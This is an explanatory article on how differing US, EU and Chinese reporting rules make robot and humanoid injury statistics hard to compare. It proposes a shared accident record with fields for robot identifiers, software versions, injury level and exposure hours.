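Counting incident reports can make a car look more dangerous than a drone or a warehouse robot that causes the same injury, because the reporting rules differ. Suppose each of the three knocks someone over, and each person sprains a wrist. The car's operator has to report the crash because the car hit a pedestrian. The drone pilot probably doesn't have to report it, because the FAA generally counts an injury as serious only from level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The warehouse doesn't have to notify OSHA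 unless the worker is admitted to hospital, though it may have to record the injury in its own log.

Employers record one measure of exposure in their annual summaries, the number of hours their employees worked. OSHA uses it to calculate an injury rate per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. If robots injure two people in a year at a warehouse with 100 full-time workers, the rate is 2 whether the robots ran for 4,000 hours or 400,000, even though the number of injuries per robot hour is 100 times as high in the first case.

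OSHA's reports also have no field for robots, so researchers have to search the descriptions. Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen did this in a 2024 paper for severe injuries between 2015 and 2022. They found 54 accidents with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. The stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. The robot's body affects the kind of injury, but without the number of robots in use or their working hours, the counts can't show which type of robot is more dangerous.

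Humanoids don't appear to have a reporting scheme of their own. If one falls on a worker in the US, the employer follows the same rules as for a forklift accident. If one falls on a child at home, the manufacturer may have to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The reports would go to different agencies on different forms, even if both robots were the same model and fell because of the same software update.

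The EU is adding a duty to report serious incidents involving some machines that use AI. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to bring this duty and other AI Act requirements into machinery law. According to the Department for the Economy, these requirements will apply only if the AI has a safety role and the machine belongs to a category that may need outside assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI with a safety role. The UK government expects few machines to qualify at first, so the rules could leave out many humanoid accidents.

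China is closer to having one field that a shared database would need, a unique identifier for each humanoid. Its draft plan includes common rules for assigning these identifiers, and Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* reports a separate proposal to make them tamper-proof. An identifier could connect an accident to the robot's parts and software, but it doesn't record what happened.

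### A record that different robots could share

Agencies wouldn't have to replace their forms to make the records comparable. They could add a short common section:

| Field | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accident number, robot identifier, and hardware and software versions | Accident 0412, robot 118, walking controller 3.2 | To remove duplicates and find other robots with the same flaw |
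| Body | 66 kg, 163 cm, movement level 3 | To separate effects of the body from effects of the software |
| Control | Autonomous, with an emergency stop just before the accident | To find injuries caused by the safety response itself |
| Events in order | Stop, fall, contact | To keep the fall separate from the fault behind it |
| Harm | Injury level 2, left wrist, bystander | To compare injuries from different robots |
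| Exposure | Fleet hours each month, and hours with people nearby | To calculate rates |

The accident number matters because the same event can enter two databases. If an automated car hits a delivery driver at work, the car's operator may report the crash to NHTSA while the driver's employer reports the injury to OSHA. Adding the two sets of records would count one person twice.

Companies may resist publishing some of this. NHTSA's order already lets them request confidentiality for the software version and the incident description, two of the most useful fields for finding shared flaws. An agency could publish a code in place of the version number, as long as the same version always had the same code.

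Exposure is the only field that companies would have to report even when nothing went wrong. Production figures are a poor substitute. Global Times reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but that total includes any robots still in storage, which put no one at risk. Robots could log most of the missing exposure data, since they already record when they are switched on and many can detect people nearby.
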